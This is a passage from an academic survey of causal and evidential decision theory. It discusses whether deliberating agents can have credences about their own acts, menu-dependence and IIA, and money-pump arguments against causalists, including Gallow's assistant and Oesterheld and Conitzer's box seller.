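As long as x is no more than 5, buying the ticket and doing A is at least as good as anything else you can do. You should therefore be willing to pay the full 5, which gives you a betting rate of 1. If your credence equals your betting rate, you are certain that you will do A. But then, by the weak thesis, B is no longer open to you. The same reasoning eliminates any act you think is worse than another, so the only acts open to you are the ones you may rationally choose. A theory of rational choice would then have nothing to rule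 out. Levi finds this unacceptable, so he concludes that you should not have credences about your options.

Rabinowicz objects that the table does not show what you would pay for the ticket on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be keen to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he is unsure whether he will swerve. Similarly, if you have any doubt that you will do A, you should not pay 5 for a ticket that pays at most 5. Levi answers that such doubts cannot arise, because buying the ticket and doing A is a single option, and if you choose it, you will carry it out. If you evaluate the ticket on its own, he says, you are predicting whether you will do A and no longer deciding whether to do it, and he agrees that you can then have a credence about it.

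Levi's answer defends the calculation but not the assumption that credences are betting rates. Hájek rejects this assumption because placing a bet can change how likely you are to win it. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, because he would lie awake worrying. A bet on your own act changes that likelihood even more directly, since it pays you to perform the act. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, also thinks that Levi relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. On his view, the argument shows only that act credences are hard to measure.

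Rabinowicz considers removing the interference by offering you a bet that you will forget as soon as you take it. This would work for an act you will choose tomorrow, but not for one you are choosing now, because you would have no time to forget the bet.

Hájek also questions the steps in the argument that certainty about your choice would leave decision theory with nothing to rule out. You can be certain that you will choose rationally without knowing which option is rational, and you may be deliberating to find that out. Being certain that you will not do something also does not make you unable to do it. If a shot of petrol is on the menu, you could order it with your dinner even if you are certain that you will not.

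In his 2007 paper, Levi acknowledges that his conclusion depends on equating credences with betting rates. He allows that a deliberating agent could coherently have act credences of some other kind, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" because she could not use them to calculate expected values. This claim is weaker than saying she cannot have them, but it would be enough to trouble a causalist. Vavova makes a related distinction in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016). She objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis, which she presents as a claim about whether you can rationally take evidence about your likely choice into account. Even if you could have act credences, you might still have to set them aside when you choose.

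### Recovering act credences from credences about states

Spohn thought act credences were useless because you choose the act you like most, however probable it is. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White accepts this for the choice you are currently making. Suppose you are wondering whether to get up, and you think you will probably stay in bed. If that were a reason to get up, it would make you more confident that you would get up, and you would then lose the reason.

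The man in Damascus reasons this way when he wavers between the two cities. But he is not confused, because what he expects himself to do is evidence about what is in Death's appointment book. In White's example, whether you expect to stay in bed is not evidence about anything comparable, so act credences are useless there. It does not follow that they are useless when acts are evidence about states.

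In those cases, a causalist cannot do without them. If A and B are your only options, you can rearrange the earlier equation for P(K) to get

P(A) = (P(K) − P(K given B)) / (P(K given A) − P(K given B)).

The man's credence that the book lists Damascus is 0.9 given that he stays and 0.1 given that he goes to Aleppo. If his overall credence that it lists Damascus is 0.7, his credence that he will stay must be (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. So if he has no credence about whether he will stay, he cannot have one about what the book lists, and he cannot calculate the causal utility of either city.

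If A and B are not evidence about K, the denominator is 0 and the formula does not apply. For example, your credence that it will rain does not determine a credence that you will take an umbrella, so you can have the first without having the second. In most everyday decisions, then, a causalist can accept the strong thesis and calculate as before. But if the strong thesis is true, she has no P(K) to use in the decisions where evidential and causal theory can disagree.

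Evidentialists lose much less because, as Rabinowicz points out, their theory needs credences in consequences given acts, and you can have these without credences in the acts themselves. He requires only that someone could fill in the missing credences consistently. Conditional credence then has to be basic instead of defined as a ratio of unconditional credences, but evidentialists already need this for options they are certain not to take. They do have to give up Jeffrey's original framework, which assigns probabilities to acts.

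Levi concludes that the strong thesis undermines both Jeffrey's theory and causal theory. He keeps a theory that uses only the probabilities of consequences given each option, and he accepts that it values acts just as Jeffrey's does. But he denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem when it specifies how likely each choice is given each prediction. To calculate an evidential value from those probabilities, you also need credences about the prediction, and the two together fix your credences about your own choice. This objection does not apply to Gallow's game with Less and More, which specifies only how likely each prediction is given each choice.

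Hájek argues that the connection between act credences and other credences is a reason to reject the strong thesis. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he cannot have a credence about where he will go, he cannot have one about whether she will worry. Nor could he have one about the choice of a twin who he believes will choose as he does. Levi could accept this, but he would have to say that people lose many ordinary opinions whenever they start to deliberate and regain them when they stop.

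### What act credences are for

Joyce says that causal decision theory doesn't require you to predict your own acts, but that beliefs about your own acts are essential to human agency. These claims are compatible because he distinguishes what justifies an act from what brings it about.

The formula for U(A) contains payoffs and credences in states, but no term for P(A). Joyce thinks P(A) should be left out, because "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Beliefs about your acts matter instead to how deliberation produces an act. If you see an act as under your control, you believe that you will perform it if and only if you decide to, so your credence that you will perform it equals your credence that you will decide to. As you find more reasons for the act, you become more confident that you will decide on it, and when you are certain, you have made your decision.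 This is not wishful thinking, because these beliefs are self-fulfilling.

Beliefs about your acts can have this role in every decision without being reasons for any of them. But the formula for recovering P(A) limits Joyce's claim that causal theory does not force you to make predictions. When your acts are evidence about states, using both P(K) and your conditional credences commits you to a value for P(A). "I will probably go to Aleppo, so I should stay" is bad reasoning on its own, but it is good causal reasoning if the man adds that the book therefore probably lists Aleppo. His credence that he will go then helps to justify staying, because it is evidence about where Death will be. Joyce's later treatment of Murder Lesion depends on this kind of reasoning.

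In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce adds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts, because they can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlations. He uses the name "evidential autonomy thesis" for the claim that they may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. The thesis raises a difficulty for Fortunate Prediction, where a causalist's choice between F and G can depend on the credences she starts with. Records of how other people chose seemed to support a credence of one third in each box. If she may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, the records do not oblige her to start with those credences.

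However, *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) still requires Full Information about what her acts are likely to cause. The records are part of that information because they are evidence about which boxes contain the money. She cannot accept them as evidence about the boxes but ignore them as evidence about her choice, because her credence about the prediction fixes her total credence in the two F boxes. Joyce could say that the records count until her deliberation gives her better evidence, but he would then have to say when she becomes free to ignore them.

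### Is the dispute about words?

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) raise the same question about timing, but they think that most of the disagreement between Joyce and Levi is terminological. They begin with Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined credences by the gambles a person is disposed to accept. Liu and Price compare these gambles to a bank of on/off switches whose settings reveal your credences about the world. But you cannot use another switch to measure your credence about how you will set one of them, because a gamble on a setting is just a reward for choosing it. So the strong thesis is true on Ramsey's definition.

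We can easily change the definition so that the thesis is false. Liu and Price imagine someone with a digital assistant that predicts what he will do from his dinner reservations and past purchases. If we counted its predictions as his credences whenever he had none of his own, he would have credences about the choices he was making. Joyce's change is less artificial. He and Ramsey agree that, as you make up your mind, you have a state that is directed at an act and can grow stronger. Joyce says that this state involves a belief about what you will do, while Ramsey would call it an intention and deny that it is a belief.

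Liu and Price also find that both sides accept evidential autonomy. They explain it by comparing it with ordinary belief, since in both cases you answer a question about yourself by making up your mind about something else. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you consider the weather, not your own state of mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do, you consider the reasons for each option.

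This account brings Joyce and Levi closer together, but a change of terms can't solve the problem Joyce faced over the 0.6 in Murder Lesion. If that number measures only the strength of an intention, a causalist still needs a reason to use it as a probability in calculations. Liu and Price mention in passing that, even on Ramsey's view, you could notice a partly formed intention and treat it as evidence about what you will do. You would then have act credences between the steps of your deliberation, though not while taking a step. These credences may be enough for Skyrms's model, because it recalculates utilities at the start of each round.

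In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that you can be certain you will do something and still be deciding whether to do it. Suppose you are considering whether to adopt a child, and a close friend is sure that you will. You trust her judgement, so you are sure too. You still have a decision to make, because you do not yet see the reasons she expects to persuade you. Whether you will adopt and whether to adopt are separate questions, and different considerations bear on them. Hieronymi thinks a decision is pointless when the outcome does not depend on it. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of making you ill whatever you do, there is nothing to decide, although the outcome is uncertain. If she is right, the weak thesis is false and Levi's argument loses one of its premises.

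Hieronymi calls examples like the adoption "happy cases", because you predict that you will do what you have strong reason to do. Fusco's free bus can be a happy case too. If a friend convinces you that you will go to Secaucus, you will expect to find $15 there, which gives you a reason to go. In Damascus, no confident prediction makes for a happy case. If a friend convinces the man that he will go to Aleppo, he will expect to find Death there and so have strong reason to stay. He can remain certain that he will go only if he expects to act against his own reasons. Hieronymi's argument therefore gives causalists more support in self-reinforcing decisions than in self-undermining ones.

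White defends using predictions of your later choices. He thinks that expecting to say something cruel to your mother on the phone can be a reason not to call her. His arguments against using predictions of your current choice do not apply here, because you are not yet deciding what to say to her. Nor do they prevent the evidentialist who refuses to listen to Oliver from predicting that she would take More if she listened.

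### Causal theory without act credences

If the strong thesis is true, a causalist has no P(K) when her acts are evidence about K, because P(K) would depend on her credences about those acts. She can still rank one option above another if it would have the higher causal expected utility whatever credences she assigned to her acts.

| Comparison | Lead from each perspective | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
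| More over Less | 10, 10 | More |
| Utility Cycle with C closed: B over A | 70, 70 | B |
| Utility Cycle with C open: B over A | 70, 70, −140 | None |
| Aleppo over Damascus | 8, −8 | None |
| Murder Lesion: shooting over refraining | −5, 7.5 | None |
| Free bus: going over staying | 15, −10 | None |

Causalists can therefore deny having any credence about their choice and still take More. They can also reach some verdicts that do not follow from dominance, such as taking B in Utility Cycle when C is closed, even though A pays $200 more than B if the predictor expected C.

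If C becomes available, the causalist loses her ranking of A and B. If she had act credences, she might have reversed the ranking instead. Giving up act credences therefore doesn't stop a new option from affecting how she compares the old ones. It also leaves her with no advice about the free bus, while an evidentialist who accepts the strong thesis can still compare 15 with 10 and take the bus.

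In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern discusses a way to get causal advice from the evidential formula. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 treating a choice as an intervention, which is a cause of your act that is not an effect of anything else under consideration. If your choice also gives no evidence about states it does not influence, P(K given A) equals P(K) and the two theories give the same advice. Stern argues that Meek and Glymour's suggestion does not guarantee this independence, because you can reasonably treat two things as evidence for each other without thinking that they are causally connected. He adds that, in a genuine choice, the existing chances must not favour any option over another.

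In Newcomb's problem, a player who accepts this approach should admit that she is probably not making a genuine choice, because the predictor is so reliable. She should still choose as if she were, and so take both boxes. The approach is less helpful to the man in Damascus, because he needs a credence about the appointment book that does not depend on what he expects to do, and Gibbard and Harper's story does not give him one.

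A causalist without act credences may still be able to reject an option that she cannot rank below any particular alternative. In Spencer and Wells's game, neither box beats the $40 envelope on all act credences, because a box is probably empty if she is sure she will take it. But the envelope does not have the highest causal utility on any act credences. If she rejects every option that never has the highest causal utility, she will reject the envelope without being able to say which box to take instead.

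## Consistency across menus and the money at stake

A causalist's comparison of two boxes can change when a third becomes available, whether or not she has credences about her own choice. This looks like a kind of inconsistency, and philosophers have described games in which it seems to cost her money.

### Steak, chicken and fish

In a story attributed to Sidney Morgenbesser, a waiter offers a man steak or chicken, and the man says he would rather have the steak. The waiter then mentions that there is also fish, and the man replies that in that case he will have the chicken.

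The man seems irrational because the fish should not affect how steak compares with chicken. The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the principle that adding an irrelevant option to a menu cannot make an impermissible option permissible. For example, if you may not choose X from a menu of X and Y, you still may not choose it when an irrelevant option Z is added.

Gallow shows that causalists seem to violate IIA in Utility Cycle. When only two boxes are available, Minimal CDT requires you to take B over A, C over B, and A over C. Each box is therefore impermissible in one of these pairs, including any box you may take when all three are available.

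A causalist could say that no box is permissible when all three are available, as William Harper has said about similar decisions. But you have to take one, and it is hard to see what you would be doing wrong, since the boxes are symmetrical. The causalist could instead reject IIA, as Wedgwood and David Barnett do, though Gallow would rather keep it.

He would also like to keep a principle about sequences of choices, which he calls normal-form extensive-form equivalence. If you may order something other than fish from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then you may also refuse the fish when the waiter offers it first and offers steak or chicken only if you refuse. The principle applies only if you are certain that you will stay rational, keep your desires and learn nothing unexpected.

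Minimal CDT also seems to conflict with this principle. Suppose somebody offers you box A first, and a choice between B and C if you refuse it. You know that you would go on to take C, and A beats C, so you must take A. Similarly, if somebody offers you B first, refusing it would lead you to take A, and B beats A, so you must take B. Now suppose all three boxes are on offer together. If you may take B, you may pass over A, and the principle implies that you may refuse A when it comes first. If you may not take B, you may pass over B, and the principle implies that you may refuse B when it comes first. In either case, the principle permits a refusal that minimal CDT rules out.

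### When is one decision part of another?

Both arguments assume that choosing between A and B is the same decision as choosing among A, B and C, only with fewer options. Gallow calls such a smaller decision a subdecision. A shorter menu is not always a subdecision, because the options on offer can change what you believe. For example, if a new neighbour offers you beer or lemonade and then adds whiskey, you learn something about her attitude to alcohol, which gives you a new reason to prefer beer.

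A simple test for a subdecision is whether, on both menus, each option has the same payoff in each state and you have the same credence in each state given each option. The neighbour's offer fails this test, but Utility Cycle passes it because of Gallow's stipulation about the closed box.

An evidentialist who accepts the simple test cannot violate IIA, since evidential value depends only on the quantities that the two conditions hold fixed. Causal utility also depends on your act credences, so a causalist might add a third condition, that these must be the same on both menus.

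This would make IIA empty. When X and Y are the only options, your credences in them add up to 1, so they can stay the same on the larger menu only if your credence in Z is 0. If you always leave open that you might take any available option, none of your decisions is ever part of a larger one, and IIA doesn't apply even to the man in the restaurant. IIA would have some content if the condition were weakened to require only that the ratio between your credences in X and Y stay the same. But a causalist would then violate IIA in Fortunate Prediction, where she can be as confident of F as of G on both menus.

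She might instead require the same credences in states. In Fortunate Prediction, somebody with a credence of one third that she will take each of the three boxes has a credence of 0.6 that the predictor expected an F box. So does somebody who can choose only between F and G and has a credence of two thirds that she will take F. Both therefore rank F above G. In general, payoffs and credences in states together determine causal utilities, so a causalist can't violate a version of IIA that applies only when both are the same across menus.

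Gallow objects that your credences in states can change as you deliberate. Every decision should count as a subdecision of itself, so if the decision you face after deliberating is not a subdecision of the one you faced before, it must be a different decision. You would then have left your original decision without choosing anything. Gallow finds this hard to make sense of, because facing a decision means having to choose. He adds that deliberating about a decision would be a waste of time if you no longer faced it when you finished.

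But the simple test already has a similar consequence. If a friend tells you halfway through your deliberation that the predictor is right only 60% of the time, your credences in states given acts change, so you face a new decision although you have not chosen. Gallow could reply that deliberation is different from news, because it is supposed to settle the question you began with. A causalist who follows Joyce acts on the evaluation she reaches at the end of her deliberation, so she has not wasted her time, though it is odd for her to say that she now faces a different decision.

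The dispute about IIA therefore partly repeats the original disagreement. A new option is irrelevant only if adding it changes nothing that matters to how the old options compare. Evidentialists think that only payoffs and credences in states given acts matter, while orthodox causalists think that your present credences in states matter too. Each side can state a version of IIA that its own theory never violates, so violating the other side's version is weak evidence of irrationality.

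### No New Cycles

Gallow proposes a condition that uses pairwise rational preferences instead of act credences or present credences in states, since he thinks neither kind of credence should affect what you ought to choose. Your pairwise rational preference between X and Y is the preference you ought to have if they were your only options. To find it, you keep the payoffs and states as they are and condition your credences on your taking X or Y.

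If Minimal CDT is true, these preferences form a cycle in Utility Cycle. When C is closed, you have reason only to prefer B to A. When C is open, you also have some reason to prefer A to B, because A is preferable to C and C is preferable to B. Gallow concludes that C is relevant to the choice between A and B. He therefore adds a condition, No New Cycles, to the simple test. It requires that no new option form a cycle of pairwise rational preferences with any of the old ones. Under this condition, the choice between A and B isn't a subdecision of the choice among all three boxes, so neither of his principles applies.

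The man in the restaurant cannot use the same excuse, even if he prefers steak to chicken, chicken to fish, and fish to steak. Adding fish then creates a cycle, but only rational preferences count. Nobody has tried to predict his order, and how good each meal would be does not depend on what he expects to eat, so neither causalists nor evidentialists would call his cycle rational. The cycle in Utility Cycle is rational only if Minimal CDT is true. No New Cycles therefore shows how to accept both Minimal CDT and IIA, but it gives you no reason to accept Minimal CDT if you think that rational preferences never form cycles.

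Gallow needs only one theory that satisfies both Minimal CDT and IIA to show that they never conflict under this condition, and he offers his own. It gives the same verdicts as Minimal CDT on pairs of options. On longer menus, some pairwise preferences don't count, but only ones that belong to a cycle. So if X is impermissible on a small menu because you ought to prefer Y, and a new option creates no cycle with the old ones, the preference for Y still counts and X remains impermissible.

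The same condition doesn't solve the problem for orthodox causal theory in Fortunate Prediction. With equal credences in the three boxes, a causalist pairwise prefers G to both F and F*, and is indifferent between F and its duplicate, F*. These preferences don't form a cycle, so F* counts as irrelevant. Yet the orthodox theory permits her to take F when F* is available, but not when F and G are the only options. Minimal CDT avoids the problem because it gives no verdict on self-reinforcing decisions like the one between F and G. Gallow leaves open that orthodox causalists might find another condition that would help them.

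### The assistant's offer

If a failure of IIA is weak evidence of irrationality, a foreseeable loss of money may be stronger. Gallow describes a version of Utility Cycle in which an assistant collects the box for you and the predictor tries to predict which box the assistant will end up taking. You ask for A. Before leaving, the assistant withdraws C and offers to fetch B instead for $60.

Let a be your credence that you will stay with A. Someone sure of A values A at 0 and B at 70, while someone sure of B values A at −70 and B at 0. So

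U(stay with A) = 0 × a − 70(1 − a) = 70a − 70

U(switch to B) = 70a + 0 × (1 − a) − 60 = 70a − 60.

Switching is better by $10 whatever a is, so Minimal CDT requires you to pay to switch, even though you could have had B for free by asking for it at the start. An evidentialist assigns a value of 0 to staying and −60 to switching, so she keeps A.

Knowing about the offer in advance does not help the causalist. If the assistant will offer B to someone who asks for A, C to someone who asks for B, and A to someone who asks for C, she will pay $60 to switch whichever box she names. The box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, so she loses an average of $60 a game. She would have been $60 better off, whatever the predictor had done, if she had named that box at the start and kept it.

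She will even pay to change the order in which she hears about the boxes. Suppose that if she pays $60, she will be offered B first and, if she refuses it, will choose between A and C. If she does not pay, she will be offered A first and, if she refuses it, will choose between B and C. She knows that she would take B in the sequence that costs $60 and A in the free one, so she pays. She could get B without paying the $60 by refusing A and then choosing B, but she knows that after refusing A she would choose C instead.

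Causalists say they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem because the predictor gives irrational people more money to choose from. Gallow thinks this excuse fails here, because everyone starts with one box containing $100, one containing a bill for $100, and one containing nothing. Someone indifferent between A and B would refuse to pay and break even on average.

Schwarz disagrees in *More troublesome sequential choices*. If the predictor can foresee both the box you name and whether you will switch, causalists have worse options by the time the assistant makes the offer. The figures below are for an infallible predictor.

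| | Box you named | Box on offer | Result of keeping | Result of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causalist | −$100 | $0 | −$100 | −$60 |
| Evidentialist | $0 | $100 | $0 | $40 |

This has the structure of Newcomb's problem. The causalist gains $40 by switching, and the evidentialist gives up $40 by refusing. But Schwarz grants that causalists do not have worse options when they name a box. A causalist who names A and switches to B could have named B, kept it and lost nothing. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, nobody who takes More and finds $10 could have left with more. The excuse therefore justifies switching once she has named A, but not the whole series of choices.

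Schwarz also suggests that a causalist has no stable way of choosing which box to name, so the series includes a choice that her theory does not permit. His argument relies on a table of results for someone who knows that she will switch. The table gives a loss of $160 for a player who names A as predicted, but that figure wrongly counts the bill in box A, which she gives up when she switches. She actually gets box B, which is empty, and loses only the $60 fee. In the corrected table, naming one of the other boxes in that state would gain her $40, and naming the other would lose her $160. The remaining states are symmetrical, so if she thinks each box is equally likely to have been predicted, she values all three options at −$60 and has no reason to change her mind. She can therefore name a box without breaking any causalist rule, and she will still pay to exchange it.

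### Selling boxes to causalists

The assistant's offer requires at least two choices, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game in which a causalist can expect to lose money through a single choice. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she expected you not to buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate.

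A box that you buy for $1 has a 25% chance of containing $3, so the evidential value of buying it is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An evidentialist declines and keeps her dollar.

A causalist values each box using her present credence that it contains money. Let p₁ and p₂ be her credences that the seller expected her to buy box 1 and box 2. Each box contains $3 unless the seller expected her to buy it, so her credences that box 1 and box 2 contain money are 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ can't add up to more than 1, at least one of them is at most 0.5. So at least one box has a causal utility of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, and she buys it. Once she has paid, she thinks the box is probably empty and regrets her purchase.

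In Spencer and Wells's game with the $40 envelope, a causalist rejects the safe option for a similar reason. She only misses out on some money in that game, but in this one she pays the seller her own money, which gives the seller an incentive to play. A causalist might point out that people who decline have better opportunities, because the seller has usually filled both boxes for them. But the buyer could have kept her dollar whatever the seller had predicted, so she can't blame her loss on the lack of a better option.

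Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, offers on Monday to cancel the sale for $0.20, and otherwise offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, a causalist knows that she will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, but she may not know which. She treats this future act like any other event and expects to lose $0.25 by it. So she pays $0.20 to cancel the sale, although she could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

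A Dutch book is a series of deals that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts all of them. In this case, the agent pays on Monday because they expect to choose as a causalist on Tuesday, so an evidentialist who expected to become a causalist overnight would also pay. Offering to undo the sale afterwards for a fee would work less reliably, because a causalist who foresaw the offer might not buy a box at all.

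### Can a causalist decline the boxes?

This trick works even if the seller predicts buyers only slightly better than chance. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in a box instead of $3. A causalist still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but buyers find only about $0.95 on average. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human visitors to a website and has reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller knows its code, she can predict it perfectly.

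Tossing a coin would make the buyer unpredictable, but a causalist never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box she thinks best. The seller can also threaten to empty both boxes on seeing the buyer toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a causalist would choose a box without it.

Schwarz replies that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer uses the credences she had before she deliberated. He thinks an act must have the highest causal utility at the moment of choice. Buying either box fails this test, because once you are sure you will buy it, the other box looks better. Declining fails too, because if you are sure you will decline, both boxes are probably full. Schwarz recommends staying undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how your indecision will end, you can expect a profit and will do better than an evidentialist.

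But suppose her predictions are 75% accurate however you come to act, and that when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have made either of the other two predictions. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, you end up with a credence of one half in buying each box. You then give each box a 56% chance of containing money, and you value buying it at about $0.69. Someone who follows Joyce may therefore buy either, and buyers still lose $0.25 on average. Schwarz would not accept this as a stable stopping point, because he values a state of indecision by the results it leads to. He thinks declining is then intuitively better than buying, though he can also understand the view that no option is either permissible or forbidden.

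Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends causalists by appealing to risk aversion. The paper applies Lara Buchak's theory to the game with the envelope. On this theory, you value an act by starting with its worst possible result and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability. Solomon's examples use the square of the probability. If you have a credence of 0.5 that the predictor expected you to take the envelope and 0.25 that she expected each box, a box is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25 to you, so you should take the $40.

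Solomon uses this result to answer Jack Spencer's example of two rooms, which resembles the seller's offer on Monday. In the first room you get $35, and in the second you play the game with the envelope. An ordinary causalist takes the $35 because she expects that in the second room she would choose a box that is probably empty. A risk-averse causalist expects to take the envelope, so she enters the second room, where she can get $40.

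This defence is weaker if she keeps deliberating. As she becomes more confident that she will take the envelope, she thinks it more likely that each box contains $50. Solomon calculates that with a 90% accurate predictor, she ends up indifferent among the three options, with a credence of about 0.85 that she will take the envelope. But if she predicts her choice with those credences, she has about a 13% chance of leaving the game with nothing. Under the same risk-averse rule, the game is worth only about 30 to her, so she takes the $35 after all.

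Solomon does not discuss the seller's boxes, but his method gives a similar result there. Buying a box is worth −1 + 3 × P(money)², which is positive only if P(money) is above about 0.58. If the seller's errors are evenly spread, the buyer ends deliberation with a credence of only about 5% that she will decline. On Monday, using those credences, she would pay up to about $0.80 to avoid the sale. Risk aversion therefore makes her slightly less likely to buy on Tuesday, but willing to pay much more on Monday to avoid the offer. A more risk-averse buyer would decline more often, but if she became certain that she would decline, the boxes would always become attractive again.

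Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different change, letting the buyer have a set of credences for each possibility instead of a single one. Some make box 1 likely to be empty, and others make box 2 likely to be empty. If she judges each act by the credences least favourable to it, both purchases have a negative value and she declines. She would still take More in Newcomb's problem, because it dominates Less.

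### Successive selves

Gallow accepts that a causalist will lose an average of $60 a game to the assistant, and calls this an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons. In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, each herder acts rationally in putting one more animal on a shared pasture, because he gains by it whatever the others do, but together they ruin the pasture and all end up worse off. Gallow thinks that someone who cannot bind herself to a plan is like a series of separate people who cannot coordinate, so her total loss does not show that any of her choices was irrational.

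Schwarz doubts the comparison because herders who cared only about the total good of the village would not ruin the pasture. The causalist who names a box and the causalist who later pays to switch both want the same person to have as much money as possible.

They might still disagree because their credences differ. Before she names a box, she may think the three predictions equally likely, so it seems that switching would only cost her $60. After naming A, she thinks the predictor probably expected her to end up with A or B, and in both cases B contains $100 more than A. Schwarz argues that even this disagreement disappears if she thinks carefully. If the predictor is infallible, the next box contains $100 more than the one she will name, whether or not he expected her to switch. So she has reason to want to switch even before she knows which box she will name.

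If Schwarz is right, the trouble comes from a single set of circular preferences. She would rather name A and switch than name A and keep it. She would rather still name B and keep it, since that gets her the same box for free. But she would also rather name B and switch than name B and keep it, and she would rather name A and keep it than do that, which completes the circle. The comparison with herders does not explain why such a circle is rational. The only part of Gallow's defence that survives is the point that she cannot bind herself. If she could, she would name a box and keep it.

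Gallow adds that evidentialists also lose money in some sequences, as in Wells's game with the light. Anyone who rejects causal theory because of the assistant's offer should therefore take Wells's argument against evidential theory just as seriously, and a causalist who excuses her own loss has to give up Wells's argument. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the epistemic assumptions that make the two theories look inconsistent over time, every theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates has similar trouble.

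Oesterheld and Conitzer think that some changes of mind are easier to excuse than others. In Newcomb's original game, a causalist would pay to bind herself to taking only the opaque box before the predictor examines her. Afterwards she would not, because she can no longer influence what is in it. If both boxes are transparent, an evidentialist would pay to bind herself in the same way before she looks, but not after she has seen the money. In both cases something happens that explains the change, but nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already filled the boxes, and the causalist learns nothing new about them. She sees the purchase differently on Tuesday only because she is now deciding whether to make it.

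This distinction favours evidentialists, who pay in Wells's game to avoid seeing a light that would give them new evidence. It makes Gallow's comparison between the two kinds of loss inexact, though it does not show that evidentialists are right to pay.

Perhaps a rational person carries out the best plan she could have made, unless she learns something unexpected. Gallow notes that causalists and evidentialists can both accept this, and that neither would then face objections of this kind. A causalist who kept to her plans would refuse to pay the assistant. She would also refuse the seller's offer on Monday, because planning to buy nothing is $0.20 better than paying to cancel the sale. But she would plan to buy a box on Tuesday, since the seller filled the boxes on Sunday and buying still has the higher causal utility. She would avoid a certain loss of $0.20 but lose $0.25 on average.

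She would also need to know when her planning began. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is examined by the predictor on Friday, and plays Newcomb's original game on Saturday. If she must follow the plan she would have made before her first decision, she should take only the opaque box. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the examination and she should take both boxes, but it is hard to believe that a decision about a peppermint could make this difference.

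When the seller makes a single offer on Tuesday, there is only one choice to make, so appealing to plans or successive selves cannot excuse the purchase. But Minimal CDT does not require that purchase. For any two of the three options (box 1, box 2 and declining), whichever one you are sure of choosing looks worse than the other, so the principle doesn't determine which to choose. A causalist can therefore keep Minimal CDT and decline the boxes if she gives up the orthodox rule for comparing acts by her present credences.

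## Causal theories that do without self-prediction

A causalist who gives up the orthodox rule needs another way to compare her options. She could use only the values of U_B(A), the causal utility A would have if she learned only that she will do B. She can calculate these values without predicting her own choice, so a theory that uses nothing else does not need act credences.

A causal theory that does without self-prediction may still have menu effects. A theory has a menu effect if adding an option can change how the old options compare, even though their payoffs and your credences in states given acts stay the same. Evidential theory doesn't use credences about your own acts and has no menu effects, and several philosophers have looked for a causal theory of which both are also true.

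### Three crates

Hare and Hedden discuss decision dependence in theories of what you subjectively ought to do, meaning what you ought to do given your beliefs. For example, if a host offers you delicious hors d'oeuvres and you don't know they carry lethal botulism, you subjectively ought to eat them. This kind of "ought" obviously depends on your beliefs, but it is less obvious that it should depend on your beliefs about the choice you are now making.

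Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* describes one of Hare and Hedden's cases. A perfectly reliable demon has predicted which of three crates you will choose and has filled them based on that prediction.

| | Prediction: A | Prediction: B | Prediction: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hare and Hedden argue that causalists are committed to the implausible view that only C is permissible. Their premise is roughly that a rational and self-aware causalist will not choose an act that looks worse than another once she supposes that she has chosen it. This excludes A, because someone sure she will choose A expects 1 more from B than from A. It also excludes B, because someone sure she will choose B expects nothing from B and 1 from C. Someone sure she will choose C expects all three crates to be empty, so she has no reason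 to switch. She leaves with nothing, while people who choose A leave with 1,000.

With a credence of one third in each crate, B is worth about 333.7, A about 333.3 and C about 0.3, so a causalist who applies the orthodox rule to these credences takes B. She reaches C only if she keeps deliberating until her evaluation is stable. She can then defend C by saying that the demon left all the crates empty, so she lost nothing by choosing C. She rejects A because B never pays less and sometimes pays more, which is also the usual reason for taking More in Newcomb's problem.

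The case also works only if the demon is almost infallible. If he has a 0.5% chance of making each possible mistake, someone sure of choosing C values B at about 5 and C at almost nothing, and someone sure of choosing B values B at about 5 and C at about 1. B then has the highest causal utility whatever the causalist expects to do, so decision dependence plays no part in her choice. She still gets only about 5 on average, while people who choose A get 990, but this is the familiar "Why ain'cha rich?" objection, to which she can give the usual causalist reply.

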